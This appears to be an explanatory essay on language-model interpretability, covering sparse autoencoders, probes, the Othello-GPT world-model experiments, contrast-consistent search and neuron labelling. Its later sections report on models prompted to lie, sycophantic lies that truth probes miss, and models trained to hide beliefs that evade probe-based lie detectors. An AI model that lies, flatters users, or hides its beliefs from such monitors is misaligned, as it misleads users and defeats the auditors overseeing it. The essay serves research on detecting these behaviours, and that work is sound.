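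Some latents in larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small SAE may learn six latents for three colours and three shapes, while a larger one learns nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The combinations are like the humors in Galen's model, each of which combined several qualities. The larger SAE is sparser but contains no new information.

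To look for such combinations, they trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE. It rebuilt 49,152 directions out of 2,304 more basic ones, using about four for each. It split the direction labeled "Albert Einstein" into pieces for scientists, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a latent's pieces, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

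The experiment doesn't establish that GPT-2 represents Einstein by combining "scientist" and "German". The pieces accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and the meta-SAE, like the first SAE, is designed to find sparse sums. Some pieces are also odd, such as the one for Californian cities in the latent for the Android operating system. But the experiment is evidence against treating "Einstein" as indivisible, and the transfers show that smaller dictionaries are incomplete. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

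### Why several answers can be equally good

Two SAEs can disagree without either being wrong. Take an activation that lies on a circle of radius 1, at an angle of 30 degrees. Along axes at 0 and 90 degrees, its coordinates are 0.87 and 0.50. Along axes at 45 and −45 degrees, they are 0.97 and 0.26. Both pairs rebuild the point exactly, apart from rounding:

```
0.87 × (1, 0)       + 0.50 × (0, 1)        = (0.87, 0.50)
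0.97 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0.26 × (0.71, −0.71) = (0.87, 0.50)
```

A sparsity penalty can sometimes distinguish the two pairs of axes. If the network produced only points that lie on the first pair, that pair would have the lower penalty, because only one latent would be active at a time. But if activations fill the circle evenly, the average penalty is the same for both pairs. A point at 30 degrees has a penalty of 0.87 + 0.50 = 1.37 with the first pair and about 1.22 with the second, while a point at 10 degrees has a penalty of 1.16 with the first and 1.39 with the second.

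Psychologists have dealt with this problem for about a century. *Factor analysis* explains people's scores on many tests by a few hidden quantities, called factors. It approximates a table of scores by a product LF, where F holds each person's factors and L describes how strongly each test depends on each factor. For any rotation R,

LF = (LR)(R⁻¹F)

so the rotated factors fit the scores exactly as well as the original ones.

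Eysenck's two dimensions of personality, which closely match the four temperaments, came from this method. In 1970 the psychologist Jeffrey Gray proposed rotating them by about 45 degrees. One new axis, anxiety, runs from sanguine to melancholic, and the other, impulsivity, runs from phlegmatic to choleric. Questionnaires alone aren't enough to establish whose axes are right, so Gray relied on evidence about causes, including how drugs change animals' reactions to punishment and reward.

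Even when the mathematics gives a single factor, there may be no single thing behind it. In the early twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests rise and fall together in a particular pattern. He explained this by general intelligence. If test i depends on a general factor with strength gᵢ, and everything else about the tests is independent, then the correlation between tests i and j is

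rᵢⱼ = gᵢ × gⱼ

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson produced nearly the same pattern by throwing dice. Thomson added up dice to make artificial test scores and let some tests share dice, but used no general factor. A later version of the argument shows why this works. Suppose that the mind has N small, independent elements and that test i draws on a random share pᵢ of them. Tests i and j then have about Npᵢpⱼ elements in common, so their correlation is about

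rᵢⱼ = Npᵢpⱼ / √(Npᵢ × Npⱼ) = √pᵢ × √pⱼ

This is Spearman's pattern, with √p in place of g. Three tests that use 64, 36 and 25 percent of the elements would have pairwise correlations of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, just as if they depended on general intelligence with strengths of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. A latent that appears with every seed could, like Spearman's factor, accurately summarise how activations vary together while the network computes with many smaller parts.

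The rotation problem may explain why so many latents do not reappear in repeated runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from different seeds lie in much the same *subspace*, a flat region such as a plane within a room. They suggest that each run divides this subspace along different axes. But by their measure the subspace takes up roughly 60 percent of GPT-2's dimensions, and even a random one of that size would capture about 60 percent of the variation in any set of directions, so some overlap is expected by chance. Their better evidence is that the few dimensions that best summarised one seed's unstable latents also fitted another seed's closely.

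Li's experiment is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Besides comparing single latents, Li tried to imitate each latent with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE. If the two SAEs had divided the same region differently, a combination should often have worked where a single partner failed. For pairs with similarities of 0.7 or less, it almost never did, with at most 11 such pairs passing in any setting, out of at least 544. Image networks may differ from GPT-2, and a weighted combination can't change which inputs activate each latent. But sharing a region is not enough to make two sets of latents interchangeable.

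### What each tool can detect

Changing the type of SAE changes what it can find. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out the assumptions built into several designs about how a network arranges its concepts. In two dimensions, for example, a ReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a straight line, so it can't single out a cluster of points that is surrounded by other clusters.

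| Type of SAE | A latent is active when | Works best if | Trouble with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | the activation is on one side of a flat boundary | a flat boundary separates each concept from the others | a concept surrounded by others |
| TopK | it is among the k strongest latents | concepts lie at different angles and need equally many latents | concepts that need more than k latents |
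| SpaDE | the activation is close enough to its reference point | distance separates the concepts | concepts that overlap, and splitting one concept too finely |

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE themselves, to show that a different assumption would uncover different things. They tested all four types on artificial clusters and scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent is active on every point in one cluster and nowhere else. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on an outlying cluster but at most about 0.5 on one near the centre, while SpaDE scored 1 on both. In another test, the clusters varied along different numbers of dimensions, from 6 to 126. TopK accounted for 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

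TopK recovered Korznikov and colleagues' equally common artificial features almost perfectly, which fits this account because each activation there contained about 20 features. It is less clear how closely the clusters resemble the inside of a language model. Hindupur and colleagues treat each cluster as a concept and assume that only one concept is present at a time, but a sentence can be sarcastic, French and about football at once.

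Their results make it harder to test a latent by switching tools. If a latent disappears under another type of SAE, it may have been an artifact of the first type, or the second type may be unable to detect it. Agreement between ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs is also weaker evidence than it seems, since both rely on flat boundaries, much as the laboratories that found mesosomes all relied on the same chemicals.

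*Feature absorption* shows that an SAE can distort even an undisputed category. *A is for Absorption* (2024) examines how SAEs represent the first letter of a word. An SAE may have one latent for words beginning with L and another for the word "lion" (Paulo and Belrose's example). Representing "lion" as both a lion and an L-word takes two active latents, but one is enough if the "lion" direction also includes the information about the letter. The sparsity penalty therefore favors keeping the L latent inactive on "lion", although the network still has that information.

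Researchers can measure absorption because they know how every word is spelled. In the usual procedure, which *Tree SAE* (2026) describes, they use a probe to find the direction that best indicates a word's first letter, use a second test to pick out the SAE latents that best detect that letter, and count the words on which those latents fail. In *A is for Absorption*, no Gemma Scope SAE identified first letters as well as a simple linear probe, and adjusting the settings reduced absorption without removing it. Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data didn't reliably help.

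For an audit, absorption is worse than a vague label. A latent labeled "deception" could activate on most examples of deception but fail to activate on a common type of fraud, because a separate latent for that fraud had absorbed the information. Examining the passages that activate the "deception" latent most strongly would not reveal the gap.

### Weekdays, line breaks and other curves

The weekday circle doesn't fit an SAE's assumption that each feature lies along a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found this circle, and a similar one for the months, in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They call a multi-dimensional feature *irreducible* if no choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other and are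 both nonzero at most points. On a unit circle, for example, the vertical coordinate must be 0 when the horizontal one is 1.

SAEs represent circles awkwardly. A few latents along two axes could reconstruct every point, but two of them would usually have to be active at once, so it is sparser to use many latents that each point to a different part of the circle. Engels and colleagues used this to find the circles, by grouping latents with similar directions and looking at the shape each group formed. They also intervened on the circles during tasks such as working out which day comes two days after Monday, and concluded that the models calculate with the circle as a unit.

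The circle of weekdays may not be continuous. In *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim moved an activation around the circle at constant speed near the beginning of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how the later layers responded. The response changed in seven steps, little near each day and quickly between days. It should have changed steadily if every point on the circle meant something. The same movement near the end of the network had a smoother effect, which may be why others had reported smooth changes.

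Gupta and colleagues then looked for anything that might fill the gaps between days. They tested time of day, since late Tuesday is nearly Wednesday. Mentioning a time shifted the activation by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. Moving the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, but moving it in a separate late-to-early direction changed the prediction by one or two hours. Activations from ordinary web text also clustered around the seven days.

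A researcher who draws a smooth circle through the seven points for the days of the week may be adding structure that the network doesn't have. An SAE with one latent per day could be more accurate than the circle, provided it doesn't obscure the order of the days.

The opposite happened in Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives text as tokens, not letters, so it has to keep count of the characters in the current line and compare the total with the width of earlier lines. Using a close relative of an SAE, with 10 million latents, the researchers found ten latents for the character count. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between about 45 and 65.

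The ten latents were pieces of one curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of its variance. Two or three neighbouring latents together reconstructed each point fairly well, with slight kinks, like a curve drawn in short straight strokes. Unlike the gaps between weekdays, the stretches between these latents contain real cases, because the count passes through every value as a line of text gets longer.

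Interventions supported the idea that the model uses the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly any worse at other predictions. When they replaced the activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, the model changed its decision about whether to start a new line. They also found that parts of the network detect the end of the line by rotating the curve for the current count until it lines up with the curve for the line width. This produces a strong signal when the two numbers are a certain distance apart. The process is much easier to follow as the movement of a curve than as connections between dozens of latents. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces in the second description a "complexity tax".

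Their account also suggests that relying on probes alone can mislead. A linear probe explained 98.5 percent of the variance in the character count, even though the model doesn't store the count along a straight line. When they first tried to study the task with only probes and interventions, they made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They learned where to look by examining the latents. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports latents with similar hill-shaped responses in openly available models, though automatic labels often missed the latents' role in counting.

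Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied such shapes more generally. In theory, an SAE could *capture* a concept manifold with a small, fixed group of latents, such as two axes for a flat circle. It could also *tile* the shape with latents that each cover one patch. On Llama 3.1 8B, five types of SAE did something in between, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. Many overlapping latents covered the same shape, and rebuilding it took far more latents than the shape has dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that responded to the decade.

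Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains several failures of SAEs. Different seeds can tile the same curve in different, equally valid ways, so their latents don't match. Changing a single latent often works badly because it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. They recommend studying groups of latents, and found that grouping latents that tend to be active together, or tend not to be, works better than grouping those that point in similar directions. With this method they recovered shapes for temperature, colour and political bias without specifying those concepts in advance.

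Their argument can go wrong if researchers start to see curves where the network has none. Their list of manifolds includes the weekdays, with the SAEs' patches for single days counted as fragments of a larger shape. If Gupta and colleagues are right, the boundaries between those patches are in the network itself. So anyone who proposes a curve should check whether real text produces the points between the known ones, and whether the network treats those points as intermediate values.

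### The giraffe problem

An SAE's categories can be accurate, repeatable and easy to name without being the ones the network uses. The same could be true of the humors in Galen's model. Suppose a network represents animals with two perpendicular directions, size and furriness, and its later layers use only these. A giraffe has a size of 0.9 and a furriness of 0.3, and a rabbit has a size of 0.1 and a furriness of 0.9.

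The sparsity penalty is again lower for the combination. Rebuilding the giraffe from size and furriness gives a penalty of 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, while a single giraffe latent gives about 0.95. An SAE with enough latents will therefore tend to learn one for each animal. The advantage grows with the number of qualities. If the network used 50 qualities to describe 1,000 kinds of animal, an SAE with one latent per quality would need dozens of active latents for nearly every animal, while an SAE with one latent per animal would need only one.

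The giraffe latent would pass many of the usual tests. It would be active only on giraffes, so its label would be accurate. It would appear again with every new seed, because giraffes would always be in the same place. Removing it would also remove the information about giraffes' size and furriness, so the model's answers about them would get worse. Even a meta-SAE might not reveal the mistake, because it is designed to find directions made of a few parts, and with 50 qualities each animal would have many parts.

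If a story invents an animal with a size of 0.6 and a furriness of 0.6, the network can handle it like any other animal. An SAE with latents only for giraffes and rabbits would represent it as 0.62 of a giraffe plus 0.46 of a rabbit. The sum is correct, but it doesn't show that the network is dealing with a medium-sized, fairly furry animal.

Researchers could also use the method that Gupta and colleagues used on the weekdays, moving an activation gradually from the rabbit to the giraffe while the model answers a question about the animal's height. The answer should rise steadily if the later layers use size, but stay near a rabbit's height for a while and then jump to a giraffe's if the network sorts animals into kinds.

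## What does a successful probe show when researchers chose the category first?

Like an SAE, a probe may produce categories that the network doesn't use, because a powerful enough probe can find almost any category that researchers train it to detect. Goedecke gives an analogy in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*. Suppose that someone who can't recognise German verbs looks at a page of German while a mind-reader who knows the language watches their brain. The person's brain reacts to the letters, so the mind-reader can use their own knowledge of German to combine those reactions into a pattern that reliably occurs whenever the person sees a verb, even though the person doesn't know German.

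A probe can compute a category from simpler information in the activations, or rely on something that happens to accompany the category in the chosen examples. These two faults need different checks.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for the first fault by giving probes a task that the network could not have learned. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in a text. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Those tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

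selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was barely more accurate than the linear one, and it learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones. So its high score on parts of speech is weak evidence that ELMo represents them. On the harder task of finding which word each word in a sentence depends on, a nonlinear probe scored slightly higher on the control (93.0 percent) than on the real task (92.3 percent).

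The nonlinear probe also often mistagged the word "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, when the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the activations contained two separate clues, that the word was a name and that it looked plural, and that the probe itself combined them.

Measuring selectivity can change conclusions about where a network holds information. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Even on an untrained network, a linear probe reached 96.3 percent accuracy, with a selectivity of 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which is often enough to guess its part of speech.

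A probe's control score also depends on the network, because the probe can memorise random tags only if the activations let it tell words apart. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks because of this weakness. Its probe got 74 percent of random tags right, which made it look unselective, although another test had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalises a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule, and it doesn't require a control task.

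Random tags test only for memorisation, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that high selectivity shows that the activations encode the property. A probe meant to detect deception that had learned to detect fiction instead would still be selective, because fiction is a real pattern in the texts.

Researchers can guard against a particular correlate if they think of it. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will correct an answer it gives without reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning do this more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes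 beat their controls, so position can't be the whole explanation.

### What the input already gives away

In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), Garg offers a broader check, which is to ask how well a simple classifier can predict the category from the input text without using the network at all. Garg calls this score the floor. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input, and the useful number is how much of the gap between them a probe recovers:

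U = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to several well-known probes, setting the ceiling to 1. One set predicted the coordinates of named places from the activations of Llama 2, an open model. Short fragments of the names' spelling alone explained 61 percent of the variation in location worldwide. The probes explained 88 to 91 percent, or at least 70 percent of what spelling left unexplained, so the model seems to add some geographic information beyond spelling. Within New York City, however, spelling explained 33 percent, while the probes explained 22 percent for the smaller model and 36 percent for the larger. Those scores are not evidence that the models contain a map of the city, because borough names and numbers in the text could account for them.

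Another set of probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations with 94 to 98 percent accuracy. A classifier that used only the wording of the conversations reached 92 to 98 percent. Language models had written the conversations while playing users of a given kind, and had filled them with clues to these traits. The chatbot may still represent its users, but the probes' accuracy doesn't establish whether it does.

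### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, researchers know exactly what a network would have to represent. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

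Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the names of the squares played, in order, without the rules or a picture of the board. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. It hadn't just memorised games, because a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent on games outside its training data.

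*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the model to a crow that sits outside a window, hears two players call their moves, and begins to call out legal moves itself. The players would suspect that the crow was keeping track of the game, especially if they found two kinds of seeds on the ground, arranged in a grid that matched the board.

Li and colleagues looked for the grid with probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. The lowest error rate for linear probes was 20.4 percent, not much better than the 26.7 percent they reached on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes reached 1.7 percent, compared with 25.4 percent at best on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, apparently in a form that is "nonlinear in an essential way".

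The researchers then tested whether the model uses this information. They adjusted the activations until the probe reported a board with one square changed, and checked whether the model's predictions fitted the new board. They counted each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed as an error. Across 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked even for boards that can't occur in a legal game, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

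Li and colleagues' category was slightly wrong, even though they had an accurate probe, a random network for comparison and a successful intervention. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe using these labels classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly, whereas linear probes using black and white never did better than about 75 percent.

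The relation between the two sets of labels explains why Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". The colour of a disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = t × m

| | Disc is mine | Disc is yours |
|---|---|---|
| **Black to move** | black | white |
| **White to move** | white | black |

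Suppose the activations hold t and m along separate directions. A linear probe can only compute a sum, at + bm + k, which must be positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases require a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0, which add up to 2k > 0. The two white cases require a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0, which add up to 2k < 0. No choice of a, b and k can satisfy both. A nonlinear probe can multiply t by m, so it can compute the colours even if the model never represents colour itself.

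In the crow's grid, the two kinds of seeds would swap places after every move. An observer who assumed that dark seeds stood for black discs would be right only on alternate turns.

"Mine" and "yours" suit the task better because the rules are the same for both players, so a network that uses these categories can find legal moves in the same way on every turn. Nanda and colleagues found other signs that the model uses them, including components that respond only to one player's moves. Interventions also became simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed the model's predictions as reliably as the earlier method, with 0.10 errors on average, and adding an "empty" direction had the effect of removing a disc from the board.

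*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this result as resolving the worry that the nonlinear probe, rather than the model, had computed the board. I would draw a narrower conclusion, because the nonlinear probe had probably done only the last step, converting "mine" and "yours" into colours.

Nanda and colleagues call the choice of black and white "projecting our preconceptions". Colours seem natural to people watching the game, and once you know whose turn it is, they carry the same information as the network's own categories, which is why interventions based on them worked. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the natural description may sometimes be "in the eye of the beholder". If a network that calculates gravity has a neuron equal to the square of a distance, researchers could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of the square. But Newton's law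 divides by the square, so if later layers do the same, the second description fits the computation better. Similarly, which categories best describe Othello-GPT depends on how the rest of the network uses them.

### How much of the board does the model hold?

Garg's floor for Othello is a classifier that uses who placed each disc and when, but ignores flips. It correctly labels 80 percent of squares as black, white or empty, compared with 74 percent for the linear probe in Garg's repeat. That probe's score is therefore not evidence that the model tracks flips. With "mine" and "yours" in place of black and white, the floor is 81 percent and the linear probe reaches 98.6 percent, closing 92 percent of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy.

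The result also appears in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. They report recovering the board layout without labels with up to 99 percent accuracy, and finding similar board features in all seven models.

It is less clear whether the model always computes the board before it predicts a move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that the model first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the model often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. Few squares are empty by then, and most of them may be legal moves, so a simpler rule could be enough. Changing the model's internal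 board still changed its predictions late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the intervention. The model may therefore use both a board and some shortcuts.

Behaviour alone can't establish how accurately a model represents the board. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) cites tests in which models made predictions that didn't fit a consistent underlying state, or failed to transfer what they had learned to related tasks. But it also shows that a model can have and use an accurate representation while behaving as if that representation were incoherent.

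### Looking for truth without labels

A short program can correctly label every square on an Othello board, but nobody has such a program for what a language model has learned. If people label statements as true or false instead, the probe learns from their beliefs, and they can't provide labels for things the model has learned that they don't know.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records the activations for both versions, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that a probe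 can't simply detect the last word. Finally it trains a linear probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS got 71.2 percent right, compared with 67.2 percent when Burns and colleagues used the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. It also resisted misleading prompts. When they put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of CCS stayed above 80. (The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups of answers is the true one, so they scored each probe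 in whichever direction was more accurate.)

But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions, not just truth, fits the loss perfectly. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question. Both terms of the loss would then always be zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues tested that separately.

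Researchers tested CCS by asking whether film reviews were positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, CCS did no better than chance at judging the reviews. Many of its probes, which differed only in their random seed, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and CCS predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In another, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes then predicted Alice's answer to a new question about a company.

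Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to know that the replacement label, "Alice's opinion", correctly describes what the probes detected. In the film-review version, a probe would give the same results if it only detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the failure. CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, which is the wording of the answer, and then tends to find the next most prominent difference, which may or may not be truth. Simpler methods that ignore negation made much the same predictions as CCS, which suggests that the logical relation between a statement and its negation contributed little.

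The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had objected on similar grounds in 2023. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the two found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't identify truth. The beliefs of an astrologer or a political party can be as consistent as the truth, and representing them helps a model predict internet text. Adding more rules of logic to the loss would not exclude such beliefs, because consistent beliefs would satisfy those rules too.

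### Do truth and deception probes carry over?

Labels rule out some of these rival explanations, but only those that the examples distinguish from the intended one. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe to separate lies from honest answers on one subject and tested it on others. When trained on history, the probe scored a perfect 1.0 on the other subjects. But every lie came from a prompt that proposed a fiction game, while every honest answer came from a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt. Testing on other subjects could not reveal this, because the prompts differed in the same way in every subject.

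Tests that change the wording are more informative. One well-known truth probe did very well on statements that one number is larger than another, but Garg found that wording alone predicted the labels with 99 percent accuracy. When researchers trained probes on number comparisons and tested them on Spanish-to-English translations, accuracy from wording alone fell to chance, but the probes still reached 97 percent. This is good evidence that the probes detect something more general than wording.

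A probe trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements was right only 7 percent of the time in a model with 13 billion parameters. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the probe must have tracked something that predicted the right answer in training and the wrong one in testing, such as whether the first number was larger. In a model with 70 billion parameters, a probe trained and tested the same way was right 55 percent of the time, which is close to guessing.

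Truth probes sometimes carry over better in larger models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that they failed to carry over from plain statements to negated ones on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, and succeeded on all six in Llama 3.1 70B. But *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that the directions for different tasks were mostly close to perpendicular, and that training on a mixture of tasks didn't solve the problem. It studied whether a model's own answers were correct, though, while many other experiments use the truth of given statements, and a model could represent one of these consistently and not the other. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes also carry over much less well when a task takes even a few more steps.

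*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four. They failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and one other type of lie. Probes trained on that other type scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so they tended to rank true examples below false ones. Sycophancy was closer to the other types in models that had not had their final training as chatbots. How much a "truth" category covers may therefore depend on how developers trained the model, as well as on what people mean by the word.

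Researchers can put lie detectors through a harder test when they have some independent evidence of what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors, two of them probes. Across 31 models prompted to lie, all four did better on the more capable ones. Both probes did much worse on 13 models trained to hide beliefs that the models revealed in their written reasoning. A detector that read the reasoning still reached 82 percent, partly because Cooney had chosen models whose beliefs were visible there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

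*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail to generalize to cases where the transcript contains no sign of the lie. An auditor would most need a probe in those cases, since anyone can look for lies that are evident in the text.

### From a probe to a feature

A successful probe by itself shows that a classifier of a given power can separate a given set of examples using the network's activations. Training the probe on random labels can show how much it might have memorised, while a baseline and a random network show how much information was available without the trained network. If a simple probe beats all three, the trained network has probably made the information easier to read. This is useful evidence that the information is present.

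To show that the network uses the information, researchers also need an intervention. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) requires evidence from both probing and intervention before saying that part of a model represents a concept.

The Othello experiments show that even a good probe and a successful intervention may not identify the right category. Researchers also have to compare the category with its rivals, using cases that the rivals would classify differently, as Nanda and colleagues did with colours and players. For a deception probe, those cases would include honest fiction, lies told without role-play, and true statements meant to mislead. If the probe responds to fiction rather than deception, its label is wrong even if the probe scored well on the original test.

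Failed probes need equally careful interpretation. Li and colleagues' linear probes did poorly on an Othello-playing network because they classified pieces as black or white, while the network represented them linearly as the current player's or the opponent's. Similarly, an auditor who finds no direction for deception may have probed for a category that the model divides up differently.

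## Do the names of features come from the network or from the people reading it?

Researchers usually name a neuron or a latent by reading the texts that activate it most, so the name depends on which texts they read. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The questions from the website Quora that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events on a particular date, such as a football club entering talks about a new stadium, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who read only one of these lists could have confidently given the neuron a label that did not fit the other two.

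Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets had activated anything. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets from neurons, compared with 14 percent of the sets drawn at random. But they also found one in 82 percent of the sets from random directions, which nobody has reason to think BERT uses. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

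Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mostly to geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be close together and resemble each other. Different collections of text also occupy different regions of activation space, so the sentences farthest along the same direction can share a different theme in each collection. Similarly, the northernmost towns of Norway are fishing ports and those of Italy are in the Alps, though "north" means neither fishing nor mountains.

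Some meanings did carry over. For about 6 percent of word-neuron pairs, in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, the word became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, as the neuron's activation increased. That is about twice the share expected if the trends in the two collections were unrelated. Labels based on a single collection are therefore risky, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking them on several.

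### Confident labels with high error rates

In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and scored each label by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activity from it. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 labels sampled from the top-scoring 0.6 percent. They checked whether each neuron responded to phrases that fitted its label, and whether the texts that activated the neuron fitted the label.

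The neurons responded to only 64 percent of the phrases that fitted their labels, and only half of the texts that activated them fitted the labels. A neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The labels still did much better than ones that Huang and colleagues assigned to neurons at random, which got almost nothing right. But GPT-4's confidence did not predict which of the top labels were accurate.

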